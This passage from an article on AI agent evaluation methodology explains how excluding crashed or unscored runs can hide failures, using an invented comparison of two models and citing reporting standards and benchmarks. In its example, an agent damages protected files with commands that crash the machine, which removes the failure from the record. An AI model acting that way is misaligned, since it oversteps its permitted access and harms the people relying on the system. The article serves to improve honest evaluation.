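The rule kept 44 of A's 46 known failures but only 24 of B's 46. B often damaged protected files with commands that also crashed the machine, and the crash removed the run from the record. Writing the rule in advance and applying it blind did not prevent this, because the rule was related to the outcome.

The evaluator can exclude the 60 runs that ended before the agent's first action if they came from one faulty server and were spread evenly across the tasks. The other excluded runs belong in the estimand, since the machine worked until the agent broke it or the grader returned no verdict. The evaluator also tries two other rules.

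| Rule | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude every error and missing verdict (original rule) | 44/1,940 = 2.27% | 24/1,940 = 1.24% |
| Exclude runs that never started or have no grader verdict | 45/1,946 = 2.31% | 45 to 48 of 1,970 = 2.28% to 2.44% |
| Exclude only runs that never started | 46/1,960 = 2.35% | 46 to 49 of 1,980 = 2.32% to 2.47% |
| As above, but count every crash caused by the agent as a failure | 51/1,960 = 2.60% | 55/1,980 = 2.78% |

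The ranges for B allow for the three unclear runs. Only under the original rule does B look safer than A or have an observed rate below 2%, so the evaluation no longer supports either of the developer's claims. The evaluator also can't conclude that B is worse than A or that B's true rate is above 2%, because sampling error alone could account for gaps this small.

The evaluator has now changed the rule after seeing the results, and has a good reason for it, but readers need to know. The published statement could be this short:

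The evaluators ran models A and B 2,000 times each to estimate how often an agent on a working machine changes protected files. The original rule, written before scoring, excluded 60 runs per model for errors or missing verdicts. A reviewer applied it without seeing scores or model names. Of the excluded runs in which the agent had started work, 2 of A's 20 and 22 of B's 40 contained a failure, and three more of B's were unclear. The evaluators therefore changed the rule after seeing the results, and now exclude only the 40 runs of A and 20 of B that ended before the agent's first action. Under the original rule, the failure rate was 2.3% for A and 1.2% for B. Under the new rule, it is 2.3% for A and between 2.3% and 2.5% for B, depending on how the unclear runs are counted. These results do not support the claim that B fails in under 2% of runs or that it fails less often than A.

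### Flow diagrams and multiverse analysis

Medical researchers have a standard way to report the fourth step's counts by reason and group. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomized trials, calls for a diagram that follows participants through the study. For each treatment group, it gives the number of people assigned to the treatment, the number who received it, the number lost and why, and the number in the final analysis. In the invented evaluation, a diagram like this would have shown that model B caused 30 crashes and model A only six, a difference hidden by reporting only the total of 60 exclusions for each model. That difference is reason enough to look into the crashes even before anyone scores the excluded runs.

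*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, includes a similar account. It lists 768 scored runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, and 414 others. Of the others, 215 ended because the connection to the model's provider kept failing, 108 because the infrastructure cancelled them, and 26 because of other errors or missing verdicts. The remaining 65 were eligible but left out because the evaluators used only the three most recent runs for each agent and task. They chose runs by completion time and status, never by score, and counted a run that exhausted its memory as the agent's failure. A separate row for each agent would show whether some lost many more runs than others, but the table combines all eight.

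Psychologists call the last step of the procedure a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the reasonable choices at each stage of data processing, runs the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results. An evaluator deciding separately whether to exclude crashes, timeouts and unreadable verdicts would have eight combinations to run. The results add to a flow diagram of the exclusions by showing whether those exclusions affect the conclusion.

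Evaluators shouldn't use a multiverse analysis to pick whichever result most exclusion rules support. An evaluator could add ten small variations of the original rule, and B would look safer than A under most of the rules. Which rule is right still depends on the estimand.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Evaluators have few settled rules for setting or reporting a limit on exclusions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Several recent documents cover parts of what an exclusion statement needs.

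*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run anything, and that they document each change they make to the protocol as they go, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The protocol covers which items to include, so this advice should also apply to a decision to drop faulty tasks. The document does not cover evaluations of agents, but it says that many of its practices apply to them.

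*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a stricter record-keeping scheme, in which evaluators preregister a reporting plan by publishing or filing it before they have results. They also keep complete logs, including failures and retries, in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the runs. If the evaluator shared these logs, an outsider could produce the table of excluded runs without further help.

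*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to a study. Its example is a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Excluding unfavourable runs within a single trial has much the same effect but is harder for readers to detect.

A report has to give exclusion counts for each test, because one test in a suite might lose no runs and another might lose most of its failures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lets a general statement about a whole suite satisfy some of its criteria, which could work for an exclusion rule.

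Reporting is often incomplete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks against a checklist. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met every reporting criterion. Some recent papers do better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, publishes its exclusion rule and reports zero exclusions across 16 runs of 555 tasks. *GameEngineBench* (2026) discloses that its developers revised tests and instructions after inspecting failures by the same 11 configurations that they later ranked. Readers can take that into account, but they would need the scores from before the revision to judge its effect.

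### Fixed caps

A simpler policy would reject any evaluation that excludes more than a fixed share of its runs, such as 5%. Evaluators can announce this cap in advance, readers can check it by dividing the number of excluded runs by the total, and laboratories have a reason to repair unreliable machines.

But a 5% cap is far too loose for rare failures. With that many runs missing, a claim of "below 1%" could be false even if the kept runs contained no failures. Models A and B in the invented evaluation each had 3% of their runs excluded, so both would pass the cap, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

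The same 5% cap can be needlessly strict when faults are unrelated to the outcome. In *Accelerate Bench*, technical faults ended or invalidated 349 of 1,182 runs, about 30%. Replacing those runs does little harm if the faults were equally likely in good and bad attempts. That needs checking, because an agent that makes more calls to its provider has more chances to lose its connection. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, filtered out roughly 27% of runs as infrastructure errors, so it would also fail the cap, whether or not those errors biased the scores.

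Evaluators can also meet a cap on exclusions by rerunning attempts that don't finish, but the resulting score can still mislead. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, evaluators discard any attempt that times out or fails to execute, and retry until one finishes cleanly. The final dataset has a result for all 1,771 combinations of agent and task, so its exclusion share looks like zero. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its attempts in time and passes 70% of those. Its reported score would be 70%, but a user who gave it one attempt within the same time limit would get a finished, passing result only 42% of the time. Discarding timeouts usually biases the score. *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever the agent had produced when time ran out, and only 11.8% of those runs pass.

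A better limit would apply to only one of the two kinds of exclusion. Runs that ended for reasons shown to be unrelated to the outcome need no cap, as long as enough runs remain for the precision the claim requires. All other exclusions, including discarded attempts that the evaluator later replaced, should stay below the worst-case tolerance unless someone recovers their outcomes. In the invented evaluation, this limit would allow model B's 20 failed starts but only 15 other exclusions. Model B has 40 other exclusions, which would trigger a review.

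The limit on exclusions depends on the observed failure rate, so an evaluator setting it in advance has to use an expected rate. For a claim of "below 2%" and an expected rate of 1%, the limit is about 1% of runs. If the expected rate is 1.8%, the limit drops to 0.2%, or four runs in 2,000, and the evaluator would do better to plan to read every excluded transcript.
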